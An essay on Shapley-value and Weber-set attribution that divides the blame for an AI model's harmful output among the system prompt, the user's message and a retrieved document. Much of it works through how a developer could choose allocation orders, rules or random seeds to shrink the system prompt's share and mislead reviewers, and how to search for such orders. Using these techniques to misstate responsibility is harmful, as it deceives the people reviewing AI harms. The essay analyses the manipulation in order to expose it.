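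Raising an input's weight can lower its share. If either of two retrieved documents is enough by itself to make the harmful answer certain, each has a dividend of 1, and the pair has a dividend of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. With equal weights, each document gets 0.50. If the first document's weight rises to 3 while the second's stays at 1, the first bears three quarters of the −1 and its share falls to 0.25. Guillermo Owen noticed this effect in 1968. Dehez reports that Dov Monderer, Dov Samet and Shapley later showed that convex games are the only ones in which raising an input's weight can never lower its share. A reviewer who sees a large weight on the system prompt therefore cannot conclude that the developer has accepted more of the blame.

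### How the four sets fit together

The core consists of the efficient allocations that give every coalition at least its own value. Monderer, Samet and Shapley (1992) proved in *Weighted values and the core* that the core lies inside the set of weighted Shapley values, provided that set includes the cases with zero weights.

| Relation | Games in which it holds |
| --- | --- |
| Every core allocation is a weighted Shapley value | all games |
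| Every weighted Shapley value is in the Weber set | all games |
| Every allocation in the Weber set is in the Harsanyi set | all games |
| The core, the weighted Shapley values and the Weber set coincide | convex games only |
| All four sets coincide | only games where no coalition of two or more inputs has a negative dividend |

Dehez states the chain for superadditive games, in which two coalitions with no members in common are worth at least as much together as apart. His version includes an additional set, the Harsanyi allocations that give each player at least what that player is worth alone, and superadditivity matters for that set. The inclusions in the table hold without superadditivity. An empty core is trivially a subset of the other sets.

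The last row of the table applies to the assistant, whose shared dividends are 0.60 and 0.10. *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (Delbianco and Tohmé, 2026) gives a short proof that games with non-negative shared dividends are convex. A game is convex if v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) is at least v(S) + v(T) for all coalitions S and T. In the simple game on a coalition G, the two sides are equal unless G fits inside S ∪ T but inside neither S nor T, in which case the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. The inequality therefore holds for every simple game, and for any sum of simple games with non-negative weights. The dividends of single inputs can have either sign because they contribute equally to both sides.

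In such a game the Harsanyi set also lies inside the core. The members of a coalition S together receive all the dividends of the coalitions inside S, which add up to v(S) when v(∅) is zero. They may also receive nonnegative shares of the dividends of coalitions that are only partly inside S, so S gets at least v(S). The core therefore contains the largest set in the chain, and all four sets must be equal. Inconsistent weights make no difference here, because some consistent choice gives the same shares.

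The assistant's game also has no dividends for coalitions of three or more inputs. Delbianco and Tohmé prove that the core of any such game is symmetric around the Shapley value. Reversing the split of each pair's dividend moves every share to the opposite side of its Shapley value, at the same distance from it. This is why the Shapley value lies at the centre of the assistant's rectangle.

Even in a convex game, the Harsanyi set can differ from the core and the Weber set. Dehez considers a game with four players in which a non-empty coalition is worth one less than its number of members. The game is convex, but its dividends are +1 for each pair, −1 for each group of three and +1 for all four. Using weights that never rise as coalitions grow, he gets shares of 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.1. No player adds more than 1 to any coalition, so an allocation that gives one player 1.1 is outside the Weber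 set. The example corrects a claim by Antoine Billot and Jacques-François Thisse that weights of this kind always produce exactly the core of a convex game.

### When several inputs each suffice

A negative dividend means that a coalition is worth less than we would expect from its smaller subsets, often because the inputs are substitutes that repeat one another's effect. It can also arise in a model without interactions. Delbianco and Tohmé study a game in which a coalition's value is the variance of the model's predictions when only the features in the coalition vary. For a linear model, which adds up its features' contributions, the dividend of a pair is twice the covariance of their two contributions. If each contribution has a variance of 1 and their covariance is −0.5, the pair's dividend is −1.

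Suppose an assistant receives three inputs a, b and c, and any one of them makes the harmful answer certain. Then v is 1 for every non-empty coalition. Each single input has a dividend of +1, each pair has a dividend of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and the three together have a dividend of 1 − 3 + 3 = +1. The single-input dividends count the same harm three times, the pair dividends subtract it three times, and the three-way dividend adds it back once.

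In any order of arrival, the first input is credited with the whole 1 and the other two add nothing. The Weber set therefore contains every division of the 1 into non-negative shares, so an input's share can be anything from 0 to 1. The Shapley value gives each input one third.

The Harsanyi set is larger than the Weber set. An input's share is lowest when it gets all of every negative dividend it is part of and none of the positive dividends it could share with other inputs. For a, this gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Its share is highest when the other inputs get those negative dividends and a gets all of the three inputs' joint dividend of +1, which gives 1 + 1 = 2.

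| How the analyst assigns the shared dividends | a | b | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal splits | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| a bears ab and ac, b bears bc, b takes abc | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| a bears ab and ac, c bears bc, b takes abc | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| b bears ab, c bears ac and bc, a takes abc | 2 | 0 | −1 |

When a is the only input, the model produces the harmful answer with certainty, and adding a to any other coalition never lowers the probability of harm. Yet a has a share of −1 in the second and third rows, which a reader would take to mean that it lowered that probability. The attribution is still efficient, every weight is non-negative, and every set of weights sums to one.

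Orders of arrival cannot produce this result. For a to receive the −1 of both its pairs, it must arrive after b and c. It then also receives the +1 of the whole group, so its share is 0. The Harsanyi weights in the second and third rows assign both −1s to a but the +1 to b.

If v is monotone, meaning that adding inputs never lowers it, attributions in the Weber set also cannot give any input a negative share, which would make it look like a safeguard. They can still give a zero share to an input that is enough on its own to produce the harm.

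Derks, van der Laan and Vasil'ev, in *On Harsanyi Payoff Vectors and the Weber Set*, describe the Harsanyi set as the core of a different, convex game, in which a coalition is worth the smallest total its members can receive. This total is the sum of the dividends of all coalitions inside it and the negative dividends of coalitions that overlap it only partly. In the three-input example, a and b together are worth 1 in the original game but −1 in the new one, since they can take all three negative dividends while c takes the last +1. A developer responsible for both a and b could then report a combined share of −1 for them and a share of 2 for c, although the harmful answer is certain with or without c.

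## How far the choice of allocation can move the blame

If the reviewer will accept any attribution from the Weber set, the developer can optimise the probabilities over orders of arrival to get the most favourable shares. Il Idrissi and colleagues also treat choosing an allocation as choosing a probability distribution over orders, and they suggest changing the objective or adding constraints to obtain new allocations. They aim to make explanations more useful, but a developer can use the same procedure to look blameless.

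### Why a single order is enough

The developer's most obvious aim is to minimize the share given to the system prompt D. The developer might instead want to maximize the share given to the user's message U, or minimize the combined share of D and the document R. In each case the quantity to minimize or maximize is linear, meaning that it is a sum of the shares, each multiplied by a fixed number.

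Every allocation in the Weber set is an average of marginal vectors, so its score on a linear aim is the same average of those vectors' scores. An average cannot be lower than the smallest number in it, so at least one single order does as well as any mixture, and the developer does not need to assign probabilities to orders.

Mixing orders helps when the developer's aim is not linear. For example, a developer might worry that the lowest possible share for D looks contrived and prefer to report 0.20. Giving the order (D, U, R) probability 5/6 and (U, D, R) probability 1/6 produces shares of 0.20 for D, 0.60 for U and 0.10 for R.

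The developer could also reach 0.20 by a method that sounds more principled. The Shapley value uses the maximum-entropy distribution over orders, which spreads probability as evenly as possible. If we require D's share to be at most 0.20 and again maximize entropy, each of the three orders with D before U gets probability 5/18 and each of the other three gets 1/18. The shares are then about 0.20, 0.66 and 0.04. Every order has some probability, and the constraint is the only sign that the developer wanted D's share to be low.

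Carathéodory's theorem implies that a mixture never needs more orders than there are inputs. With four inputs, the shares must add up to 0.90, so three of them determine the fourth and the marginal vectors lie in a three-dimensional space. If a mixture uses five or more vectors, the developer can raise some of their probabilities and lower others without changing the average or the sum of the probabilities. Doing this until one probability reaches zero removes an order, and repeating it leaves at most four. For the assistant, three orders are enough because the timestamp's share is always zero.

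### From 11 to 78 percent

The table gives each input's share as a percentage of the 0.90.

| Allocation | D | U | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order (D, R, U) | 11% | 89% | 0% |
| Order (D, U, R) | 11% | 78% | 11% |
| Shapley value | 44% | 50% | 6% |
| Order (R, U, D) | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| Order (U, D, R) | 78% | 11% | 11% |

The developer can report that the system prompt accounts for 11 percent of the harmful output, and a critic can report 78 percent. Both use the same model and the same sixteen coalition values, and both sets of shares add up to the correct total.

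Two rows give D its minimum, so the developer can also choose where the remaining blame goes. The order (D, R, U) puts all of it on the user, while (D, U, R) puts some of it on the outside website that supplied the document.

Ranges this wide also occur in models fitted to real data. Delbianco and Tohmé fitted a regression to the prices of 807 mobile phones and divided the variance of its predictions among the phones' characteristics. The game is convex, so the ranges they report for the core are also the ranges for the Weber set. An allocation can assign customer ratings 30 to 63 percent of the variance, storage 16 to 44 percent, battery capacity 6 to 27 percent, and the main camera 4.5 to 9 percent. These figures describe the model's predictions across all the phones, but a safety review would usually concern one output.

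### When the ranking of two inputs can change

Many readers of an attribution look first at the top-ranked input. The difference between two inputs' shares is a linear function of the allocation, so its largest and smallest values also occur at single orders. A developer can therefore reverse the ranking of two inputs exactly when one order gives the first input a larger share and another order gives the second a larger share.

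In a convex game this is easy to check. An input i gets its smallest share when it arrives first, and an input j gets its largest when it arrives last, and one order can do both. The developer can therefore put i below j if i's value on its own is less than the drop from removing j alone:

v(i) − v(∅) < v(all inputs) − v(all inputs except j)

For the system prompt (D) and the user's message (U), the inequality holds in both directions. Each is worth 0.10 on its own, but removing U lowers the probability by 0.80 and removing D lowers it by 0.70. Either can therefore appear as the main cause.

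The document's share can equal D's but cannot exceed it, because removing the document lowers the probability by 0.10 and D alone adds 0.10. In the order (D, U, R), each gets 11 percent. A reader would conclude that the developer's instructions mattered no more than a web page, although D's Shapley share is eight times R's.

In the phone model, the developer could change some rankings but not others. If ratings arrive first and storage last, ratings get 30 percent and storage gets 44 percent, the reverse of their order under the Shapley value. Battery capacity can never overtake ratings, because its maximum of 27 percent is below their minimum.

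Outside convex games, the ranges of two inputs' shares can overlap even though the inputs keep the same ranking in every order. For example, i might reach its minimum only if k has already arrived and l has not, while j reaches its maximum only if l has arrived and k has not. No order meets both conditions, because k would have to arrive before i, i before l, l before j, and j before k. The developer then has to compare the two shares within each order.

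### What the developer cannot move

The total stays at 0.90 because the intermediate values cancel in every order, so any blame taken off one input must go to others. Switching from the Shapley value to the order (D, U, R) lowers D's share by 0.30 and raises those of U and R by 0.25 and 0.05. The developer cannot make the output look less harmful or less likely by choosing a different allocation, and needs another input that can plausibly take the blame.

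The developer cannot shift the blame to a null input, such as the timestamp or a formatting mark that the model ignores, because its share is zero in every ordering of the inputs.

The developer also cannot move an effect that an input has regardless of what else is present, such as the first 0.10 of D's share. If the system prompt told the assistant outright to give the harmful answer, and this raised the probability by 0.90 regardless of the other inputs, D's share would be 0.90 in every order. The developer is therefore least able to hide blatant instructions by choosing the allocation.

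This protection holds only if an input's effect persists in every context, so it does not cover an input whose effect another input can duplicate.

Blame also moves only among inputs that interact. If the inputs form separate groups, and no input's marginal contribution depends on which members of other groups are present, the contributions within each group add up to what that group produces alone, whatever order the inputs are added in. No blame can then pass from one group to another. For the assistant, D, U and R form one group because U interacts with both D and R, and T forms its own group.

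Even within a group, an input can receive only the joint effects it contributes to. In Dehez's damages example, three wrongdoers act in sequence, and no allocation in the Weber set makes the third pay for the loss the first two had already caused. For the same reason, the document's share cannot exceed 0.10.

These limits also apply to a developer who is responsible for several inputs. In a convex game, a group's smallest combined share is its own value, which it gets when its members arrive first. If the developer had supplied both the system prompt and the document, the order (D, R, U) would give the two together only 0.10. If the developer had instead supplied the system prompt and the user's message, perhaps as a suggested question for users to click on, D and U together would get at least 0.80 in any order.

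### Choosing for each output or fixing a rule

So far the developer has seen the coalition values before choosing an order. The reviewer could instead require one rule for all outputs, fixed before the developer sees those values. A developer might propose "system prompt first" on the grounds that the system prompt precedes the conversation. In the running example, this rule gives D its minimum of 0.10.

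The same rule can go badly wrong for the developer on another output. Leave out the document and the timestamp, and suppose that the system prompt and the user's message are each enough to produce the harmful answer:

v(D) = v(U) = v(D and U) = 0.90

If the system prompt comes first in the order, it gets the whole 0.90 and the user's message gets nothing. The developer would need the opposite order to avoid blame here.

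In a contrasting case, the output needs both inputs. Each is worth zero alone, and together they are worth 0.90. The table shows D's share under four policies.

| Policy | Harm needs both | Either is enough | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt always first | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| System prompt always last | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Shapley value | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Order chosen for each output | 0 | 0 | 0 |

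When the two kinds of output are equally common, no fixed ordering rule lowers D's average share. If the rule puts D before U with probability p, D's share is 0.90(1 − p) in the first case and 0.90p in the second, so the average is 0.45 whatever the value of p. But a developer who chooses the order separately for each output can make D's share zero every time.

A fixed rule is linear, so D's average share over many outputs equals its share in the average of their games. The developer can only pick the order that makes D's share of that average game smallest. A developer who chooses an order for each output can give D the smallest available share every time. The average of these minimums is never larger than the smallest average that a fixed rule allows.

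However, fixing a rule does not make it neutral. Suppose the developer knows from internal testing that nine in ten harmful outputs need both inputs. "System prompt first" gives D an average share of 0.09, compared with 0.45 under the Shapley value. The developer chooses the rule before seeing the output under review, but already knows which kind of failure is common.

With two inputs, running the model on each one alone is often enough to show which order helps the developer. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of how faithfully vision-language models explain their own answers, distinguishes the relevant cases by comparing the model's answer to each input alone with its answer to both together. If each input alone reproduces the joint answer, the label is "either", and if neither does, the label is "both". To reduce the system prompt's share of the blame, a developer would put it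 first when the label is "both" and last when the label is "either".

Someone who chooses an order after seeing the results can still present it as a rule. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) study explanations that tell a person what change would have reversed a decision. They call an explanation cherry-picked if it is not the best one under a ranking fixed independently of the outcome. In one of their examples, a lender has five possible explanations for refusing a woman a loan. The one with the fewest changes involves her gender, which the lender wants to avoid mentioning. After seeing all five, the lender announces a different ranking, based on the distance between the original and changed applications, which puts an explanation that doesn't involve gender first.

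The ranking by distance is standard, and so is the idea that inputs should arrive in the order the assistant received them. For an output where either input is enough, the developer could argue just as plausibly that the user's message should come first because it prompted the answer. Each justification sounds reasonable on its own. A reviewer would have to compare the two outputs to notice the inconsistency, and can't do that with a single attribution.

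Even under a fixed rule, an analyst who estimates shares by sampling can have some choice over the result. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) shows that repeated runs of the same SHAP estimator can give substantially different explanations of one credit decision, even though the model and its prediction stay the same. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) notes that one way a provider could influence an explanation is to rerun such a method until it gives a convenient answer.

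Suppose the developer in the running example estimates the Shapley value from ten random orders. The estimate for D is at most 0.22 whenever U comes before D in no more than two of them, which happens about 5 percent of the time. A developer who tries twenty random seeds has about a two-in-three chance of finding an estimate that low. With a thousand orders per run, the lowest of twenty estimates would typically be around 0.38, close to the true value of 0.40. Larger samples therefore remove most of the developer's freedom to pick a favorable estimate, and fixing the seed in advance removes the rest.

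### Finding the best order when there are many inputs

With three inputs that matter, the developer can read the best order from a table. With twenty, the number of orders is enormous, but an input's share in an order depends only on which inputs came before it. To minimise one input's share, the developer therefore only has to search the roughly half a million possible sets of earlier inputs. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) uses the same fact to group orders when calculating shares.

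A more general linear aim involves several inputs at once, but the developer still does not need to try every order. Let cᵢ be the weight the developer puts on keeping input i's share low, and let F(S) be the best score available when the inputs in S arrive first. Then F(∅) = 0 and

F(S) = min over i in S of { F(S without i) + cᵢ × [v(S) − v(S without i)] }

The formula takes each member of S in turn as the last to arrive and reuses the best score for the other members. Working up from small coalitions takes about ten million steps for twenty inputs, which a computer can do easily.

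Convex games are even easier, because an input's share is smallest when it arrives first. The developer therefore sorts the inputs by weight, from highest to lowest. If the developer cares most about D, then about R, and not at all about U, the best order is (D, R, U). Finding D's smallest share requires only the value of D alone and the value of the empty coalition.

In other games the developer has to check every coalition to be sure of the exact minimum, so most of the computation goes into running the model. Delbianco and Tohmé evaluated all 32,768 coalitions of a sales-forecasting model with fifteen features in under a minute. An assistant would take much more computation, because with twenty inputs and a hundred sampled answers for each coalition, the developer would need about 105 million answers.

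The developer may not need the exact minimum, though. Testing one order of twenty inputs takes only twenty-one coalition values, or 2,100 answers. Trying the system prompt first and then last would be enough in all the two-input examples above.

A developer who wants to search more thoroughly can fit an approximation of the coalition values that takes less compute to evaluate. Using 2,000 of the 32,768 coalitions, Delbianco and Tohmé fitted approximations with interactions among up to three features, and the best of these explained 99.7 percent of the variation in the remaining coalition values. They did not use the approximations to look for favourable orders, but a developer could, and could then evaluate the chosen order on the real model. The search might miss the true minimum, but the reported shares would still be correct marginal contributions.

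Restricting the permitted orders reduces the search further. Companeetz and colleagues study a rule that allows only orders in which causes arrive before their effects, according to a causal graph that someone has to supply. If the graph is a tree with h levels and l end points, an input has at most hˡ + 1 sets of predecessors, or 82 for three levels and four end points. The restriction may narrow the range of shares the developer can report, but it also makes the most favourable permitted order easier to find.

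### Evidence from experiments

Literature searches found no experiment in which anyone chose an allocation from the Weber set to play down the cause of a harmful output. The calculations above do not depend on one, since they follow from the definition of the set. An experiment could show how far the choice of allocation can move the blame for a real assistant's output, and whether reviewers would notice.

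The closest experiments change something other than the allocation. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), for example, examines how a vendor could make race appear less important by encoding it differently.

In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) tested how far the choice of model can change the explanation. Many models can be about equally accurate on the same data while relying on different features, so an analyst can search for one whose SHAP values support a preferred story. For each of the four most important features in each of 23 datasets, the researchers searched for a model that was at least as accurate as a standard baseline but gave that feature less importance. For 20 of the 92 features, neither of their two search methods found such a model in twelve hours.

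Simulations by Sharma and colleagues suggest why attribution is harder to move away from some features than others. When two features carry the same information, attribution can move from one to the other without a loss of accuracy, because a different model can use the second in place of the first. They conclude that if all the features are independent of one another, the analyst cannot change the SHAP values without changing the accuracy.

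Choosing an order of arrival works under different conditions, since the model stays the same and the inputs need only interact within it. The system prompt and the user's message could carry entirely different information and still produce 0.60 together, and the developer could assign that 0.60 to either one. Reviewers who check only for overlapping information would miss this.

### Whether the chosen attribution is false

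In the order (D, U, R), the system prompt's share of 0.10 is how much the probability rises when we add the system prompt to an empty input. The user's message gets 0.70, which is how much the probability rises when we then add the message to the system prompt. Anyone can confirm both numbers by running the assistant. A developer who reports these shares and names the order makes no false statement.

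Goethals and colleagues take this view of selected explanations in general. They call them "technically correct" and say the problem is that the provider chooses an explanation that serves its own interests. One motive they discuss is avoiding blame, as when the maker of a self-driving car attributes an accident to outside circumstances or human error. Sharma and colleagues describe selecting among models more harshly, as "lying through omission".

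The developer omits that the system prompt adds 0.70 to the probability once the user's message is present. The harmful output occurred with the message present, so a reviewer is likely to care more about this number than about the prompt's effect on an empty input. A reader might take "11 percent" to mean that deleting the prompt would lower the probability by only 0.10, when it would actually lower it by 0.70.

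Whether the report is false therefore depends on how it describes the numbers. "When the inputs are added in the order system prompt, message, document, the system prompt adds 0.10" is true. "The Shapley value of the system prompt is 0.10" is false, because that value is 0.40. "The system prompt had little effect on this answer" is also false, even though the developer could support it with a correct calculation.

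The claim "The system prompt was responsible for 11 percent of the harm" is harder to judge. The coalition values do not determine a unique percentage, so we cannot use them to show that 11 is wrong and 44 is right. But the claim is misleading even if no percentage is the true one, because it presents the result of one chosen order as a property of the output. The developer could have written 78 percent on the same evidence.

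## Legitimate reasons for unequal treatment of inputs

A reviewer could take away the developer's choice of order by accepting only the Shapley value, which would fix the system prompt's share in the running example at 0.40. But analysts with no stake in the result also depart from the Shapley value, sometimes for good reasons, and this rule would stop them too.

### Putting causes before their effects

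Models often use features that affect one another. A person's age, for example, affects their education, but not the reverse. The Shapley value still gives all orders of the features equal weight, including those that place education before age. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) lets the analyst choose the order probabilities to reflect known causes. An asymmetric Shapley value is therefore a member of the Weber set whose order probabilities have a causal justification.

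The main objection is to the symmetry axiom. Two features that carry exactly the same information make the same marginal contributions, so symmetry requires equal shares. But if one determines the other, as date of birth determines age, an analyst might reasonably want to give the determining feature all the credit.

Frye and colleagues describe two ways to use causal knowledge when ordering inputs. Root-cause-first orders place every known cause before its effects. A cause's share then measures how much it changes the output while its effects are still unknown, and each effect's share is only what it adds afterwards. Immediate-cause-first orders place known effects before their causes. Both methods treat all orders that meet their condition as equally likely. The analyst need not know every causal link, and an analyst who knows none gets the Shapley value.

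If a coalition's value is the model's average output over cases that match the features present, a feature that the model ignores can still get a share because it predicts another feature that the model uses.

### Sex in a model of income

In their first experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. It was right for 85 percent of the test set, compared with about 76 percent for always guessing the more common answer. They used only orders that put age, sex, native country and race before the eight other features, which include marital status and education. One in 495 orders of the twelve features meets this condition. They then averaged the shares over the test set, which divides the model's accuracy among the features instead of dividing a single prediction.

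Sex has a relatively small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric Shapley value of any feature. The asymmetric value accounts for roughly 3 percent of the accuracy, which is considerable given how accurate guessing already is. Sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which help to predict income. The Shapley value splits the credit for this shared information among the features, while orders that put root causes first assign it to sex.

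A lender with a model like this might prefer to report the Shapley value, so requiring every developer to report it would help some of them play down a sensitive input.

### Gender in two models of college admission

The second experiment uses a variant of immediate-cause-first orders to test for discrimination. Frye and colleagues generated two artificial datasets that record each applicant's gender, test score, department and admission result. In both, 80 percent of women and 20 percent of men apply to the more competitive department.

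In the "fair" dataset, admission depends only on the test score and the department, and 62 percent of men and 38 percent of women get in. In the "unfair" dataset, it also depends on a referral that is missing from the data. Two thirds of men have a referral, compared with one third of women, and 64 percent of men and 36 percent of women get in. The overall admission rates are therefore of little use for telling the two datasets apart.

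Frye and colleagues trained a classifier on each dataset and required department to come before gender in the ordering. Gender's share vanished in the fair case but not in the unfair one. Referrals were not an input to the second classifier, but gender helps predict them, so it still adds information once department is known. Ordinary Shapley values generally give gender a non-zero share in both cases, so they don't distinguish the two.

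A single applicant shows why the order matters. The admission rates in the fair dataset imply that the two departments admit about 70 and 30 percent of their applicants. Suppose a man applies to the easier department, the classifier has learned these rates exactly, and we leave out test scores. His predicted chance of admission is 0.50 with no information, 0.62 given only his gender, and 0.70 given his department, with or without his gender. An attribution must therefore divide an increase of 0.20 between gender and department.

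| Allocation | Gender | Department |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender first | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Department first | 0 | 0.20 |
| Shapley value | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Gender's attribution of zero depends on treating choice of department as a legitimate way for gender to affect admission. The data cannot show whether it is legitimate. If the university had steered women towards the harder department, a critic could reasonably put gender first in the ordering and report an attribution of 0.12.

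Whoever decides which variables count as legitimate routes therefore decides whether the sensitive input appears in the attribution. A developer could also add variables to the list, such as the relationship feature in the census data. One of its values is "husband", which all but reveals the person's sex. If relationship comes before sex in the ordering, sex can add almost nothing for that person, even if the network uses sex directly.

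### Causal orders in the running example

Inputs that arrive over time have a natural order. Frye and colleagues used this order to explain a network that detects epileptic seizures in one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. When credit was assigned in time order, the shares fell by a factor of roughly 100 after the first 25 steps, while the Shapley value spread the credit over the whole recording. The running totals of the time-ordered shares closely matched the accuracy of separate networks trained only on the steps up to each point. Shares based on a fixed order can therefore have a meaning that others can test.

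One of the assistant's inputs can also cause another. The assistant retrieved the document, R, in response to the user's message, U, so the message is a cause of the document. If the system prompt, D, makes the assistant open with a question that the user's message answers, then the prompt is also a cause of the message.

| Causal links assumed | What arrives first | D | U | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
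| U caused R | causes | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| U caused R | effects | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| D caused U, and U caused R | causes | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| D caused U, and U caused R | effects | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |

The first assumption is not about the system prompt, but it raises the prompt's share from 0.40 to 0.50. If the document must come after the message, the prompt can come before both, between them or after both. The prompt follows the message in two of these three orders, and in those it gets the full 0.60 that the message and prompt contribute jointly.

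The second assumption permits only two orders, one with causes first and one with effects first. One gives the system prompt its smallest possible share, 0.10, and the other gives it its largest, 0.70. A developer could prove that the prompt led to the message, but this would support both shares equally. The choice of order depends on what the reader wants to know.

Frye and colleagues warn that users should include causal information only after a domain expert has verified it, because wrong causal assumptions would cancel the method's benefits. They see this as a drawback that comes with the method's flexibility. They also say that regulators should not approve an algorithm for consequential decisions just because someone has supplied an explanation. The first warning is about false causal claims, so it does not cover the developer in the last two rows of the table, who has made no false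 claim.

False claims about causal order can also be hard to catch. A statistical network with arrows between features is one possible source of causal orders, but Companeetz and colleagues caution that the arrows may represent only probabilities. They do note a practical advantage of using these orders, because an exact calculation is sometimes feasible when the exact Shapley value is not.

Even a causal link with zero effect can change the features' shares of the attribution. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is "yes". The features are independent, and knowing only one of them doesn't help predict the output. When the output is 1, it exceeds the average by 1/2, and the Shapley value gives each feature 1/4. If the analyst says that the first feature causally precedes the second, with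 zero effect, then orders that put root causes first give the first feature 0 and the second 1/2. A developer would therefore need only acceptance that some link exists, not evidence that it is strong.

*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) recommends the asymmetric Shapley value as an "honest importance metric" for genetic data. It also says that the symmetric and asymmetric versions are identical when the value function treats features as independent. This is true for models whose features do not interact, but the yes-or-no example shows that it is false in general.

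### When the root cause gets less credit

In the census experiment, putting causes first never lowered their shares. The reverse can also happen, as Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, show with a simple calculation. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent, each with a standard normal distribution, and let the target be

(2X₁ + 2X₂)² = 4X₁² + 8X₁X₂ + 4X₂²

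The three terms contribute 32, 64 and 32 to the target's variance of 128. If X₁ is added first, it explains only the 32 from its own square. X₂ then explains the other 96, because the middle term can be predicted only when both values are known. The two features play identical roles, but the one added second gets three times as much credit. Kelen and colleagues get the same split in a version where X₁ is a cause of X₂.

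An input that comes first gets more credit if it shares information with later inputs, because it is credited with the overlap, but less if it works jointly with them, as the system prompt does with the user's message. An analyst who puts root causes first to emphasize them may therefore give them less credit.

Kelen and colleagues found the same effect in data on violent crime in 2,215 communities. The percentage of residents aged 12 to 29 explains 7.58 percent of the variance in crime rates, and the percentage of men who have never married explains 9.22 percent. Together they explain 22.70 percent, which is more than the sum of these figures, although we might expect less because the two are highly correlated. If age comes first, marriage is credited with the remaining 15.12 points, far more than it explains alone.

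Their remedy is to use only generalized additive models, which calculate a separate number from each feature and add the results. This removes joint effects like the middle term above. In the crime data, the two features together explain 10.83 percent, and the second gets less than it would alone. But these models can be much less accurate. On air-quality data from five Chinese cities, the additive model left 83 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 63 percent for an unrestricted one. The remedy would not help with the assistant, because the reviewer needs to explain an existing model and most of the 0.90 is a joint effect. Kelen and colleagues still consider asymmetric values highly effective where there are no such joint effects.

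*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives an example in which a causal order works better than the Shapley value. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, and both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the reading. In the paper's model, a reading of 130 after 60 grams of carbohydrates implies about a 21 percent chance of diabetes. After 110 grams the chance is almost zero, because the breakfast explains the reading. The Shapley value therefore gives a large breakfast a negative share, and a reader might conclude that eating one protects against diabetes. If breakfast is added before the reading, its share is zero, because knowing only what the patient ate doesn't change the estimated chance of diabetes.

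Martin and Haufe also find an inconsistency in causal orders. When a feature affects an intermediate variable that affects the outcome, the feature comes first in the order and gets a share. When the effects run from the outcome to the intermediate variable to the feature, the intermediate variable comes first, the feature adds nothing after it, and the feature's share is zero. Yet the feature can predict the outcome on its own in both cases.

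One proposed measure evaluates each feature as if an experimenter had set the values of the others. This avoids both problems, but the shares generally do not add up to the total. A developer could then lower one input's share without raising any other, which is impossible under an efficient allocation.

### Proportional allocations

Another reason to use an attribution other than the Shapley value is that it can credit an input the model does not use. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model adds X₁ and X₂ and ignores X₃, but X₃ has correlation ρ with X₁. All three inputs are normally distributed with variance 1, and the attribution divides the variance of the output among them.

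X₃ partly predicts X₁, so it explains ρ²/2 of the variance if it is added before X₁ and nothing if it is added after. Each case occurs in half of the orderings, so the Shapley share of X₃ is ρ²/4. With a correlation of ρ = 0.8, X₃ gets 16 percent even though the model doesn't use it, and X₁ gets only 34 percent.

Herin and colleagues use an allocation whose order probabilities come from the game itself. The proportional value gives each order a probability inversely proportional to the product of the values of the coalitions formed along the way. With two inputs, each gets its own value plus a share of their dividend proportional to that value. Proportional marginal effects apply this rule to a second game, in which a coalition's value is what the model loses when its members are removed. Removing X₃ loses nothing, so its share is zero, and X₁ and X₂ get one half each.

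They suggest reading the two results together. The zero shows that X₃ is unnecessary to the model, and the ρ²/4 shows that X₃ is still informative about the output through its correlation with X₁.

This reason for unequal treatment does not apply to the running example, where the timestamp already gets a Shapley share of zero. A developer who adopted a proportional rule would need another justification. There are also several proportional rules. One of them, proportional Shapley values, splits each dividend among its members in proportion to their individual values. Il Idrissi and colleagues use it to explain the uncertainty of predictions.

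| Rule | D | U | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Proportional value | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Proportional value of the removal game | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Proportional Shapley value | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 |

All three proportional rules have fixed formulas that do not depend on who supplied an input, but a developer who can choose among them can still lower the system prompt's share from 0.40 to 0.30.

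### The dispute over symmetry

Il Idrissi and colleagues defend this variety under the heading "Efficiency is all you need". Their main example of what this flexibility makes possible is proportional marginal effects.

Someone who wants to know whether a model uses X₃ has good reason to choose an attribution rule suited to that question. But a developer under review may want a particular answer, and if efficiency were the only requirement, the developer could attribute all of the harmful output to the timestamp.

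Il Idrissi and colleagues also recommend comparing the rankings from two allocations, because agreement increases confidence and disagreement calls for closer attention. This is good advice if the analyst picks the two allocations without knowing the results. But all four rules in the last table rank the user's message above the system prompt, so a developer could pick any two and report that they agree. Root-cause-first orders reverse this ranking if the only assumption is that the message caused the document.

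Defenders of the Shapley value reply that symmetry prevents favouritism. Herin and colleagues note that Shapley described the value as an assessment based on "either ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players". A reviewer may want this disregard, because an input's share should not depend on whether the developer supplied it.

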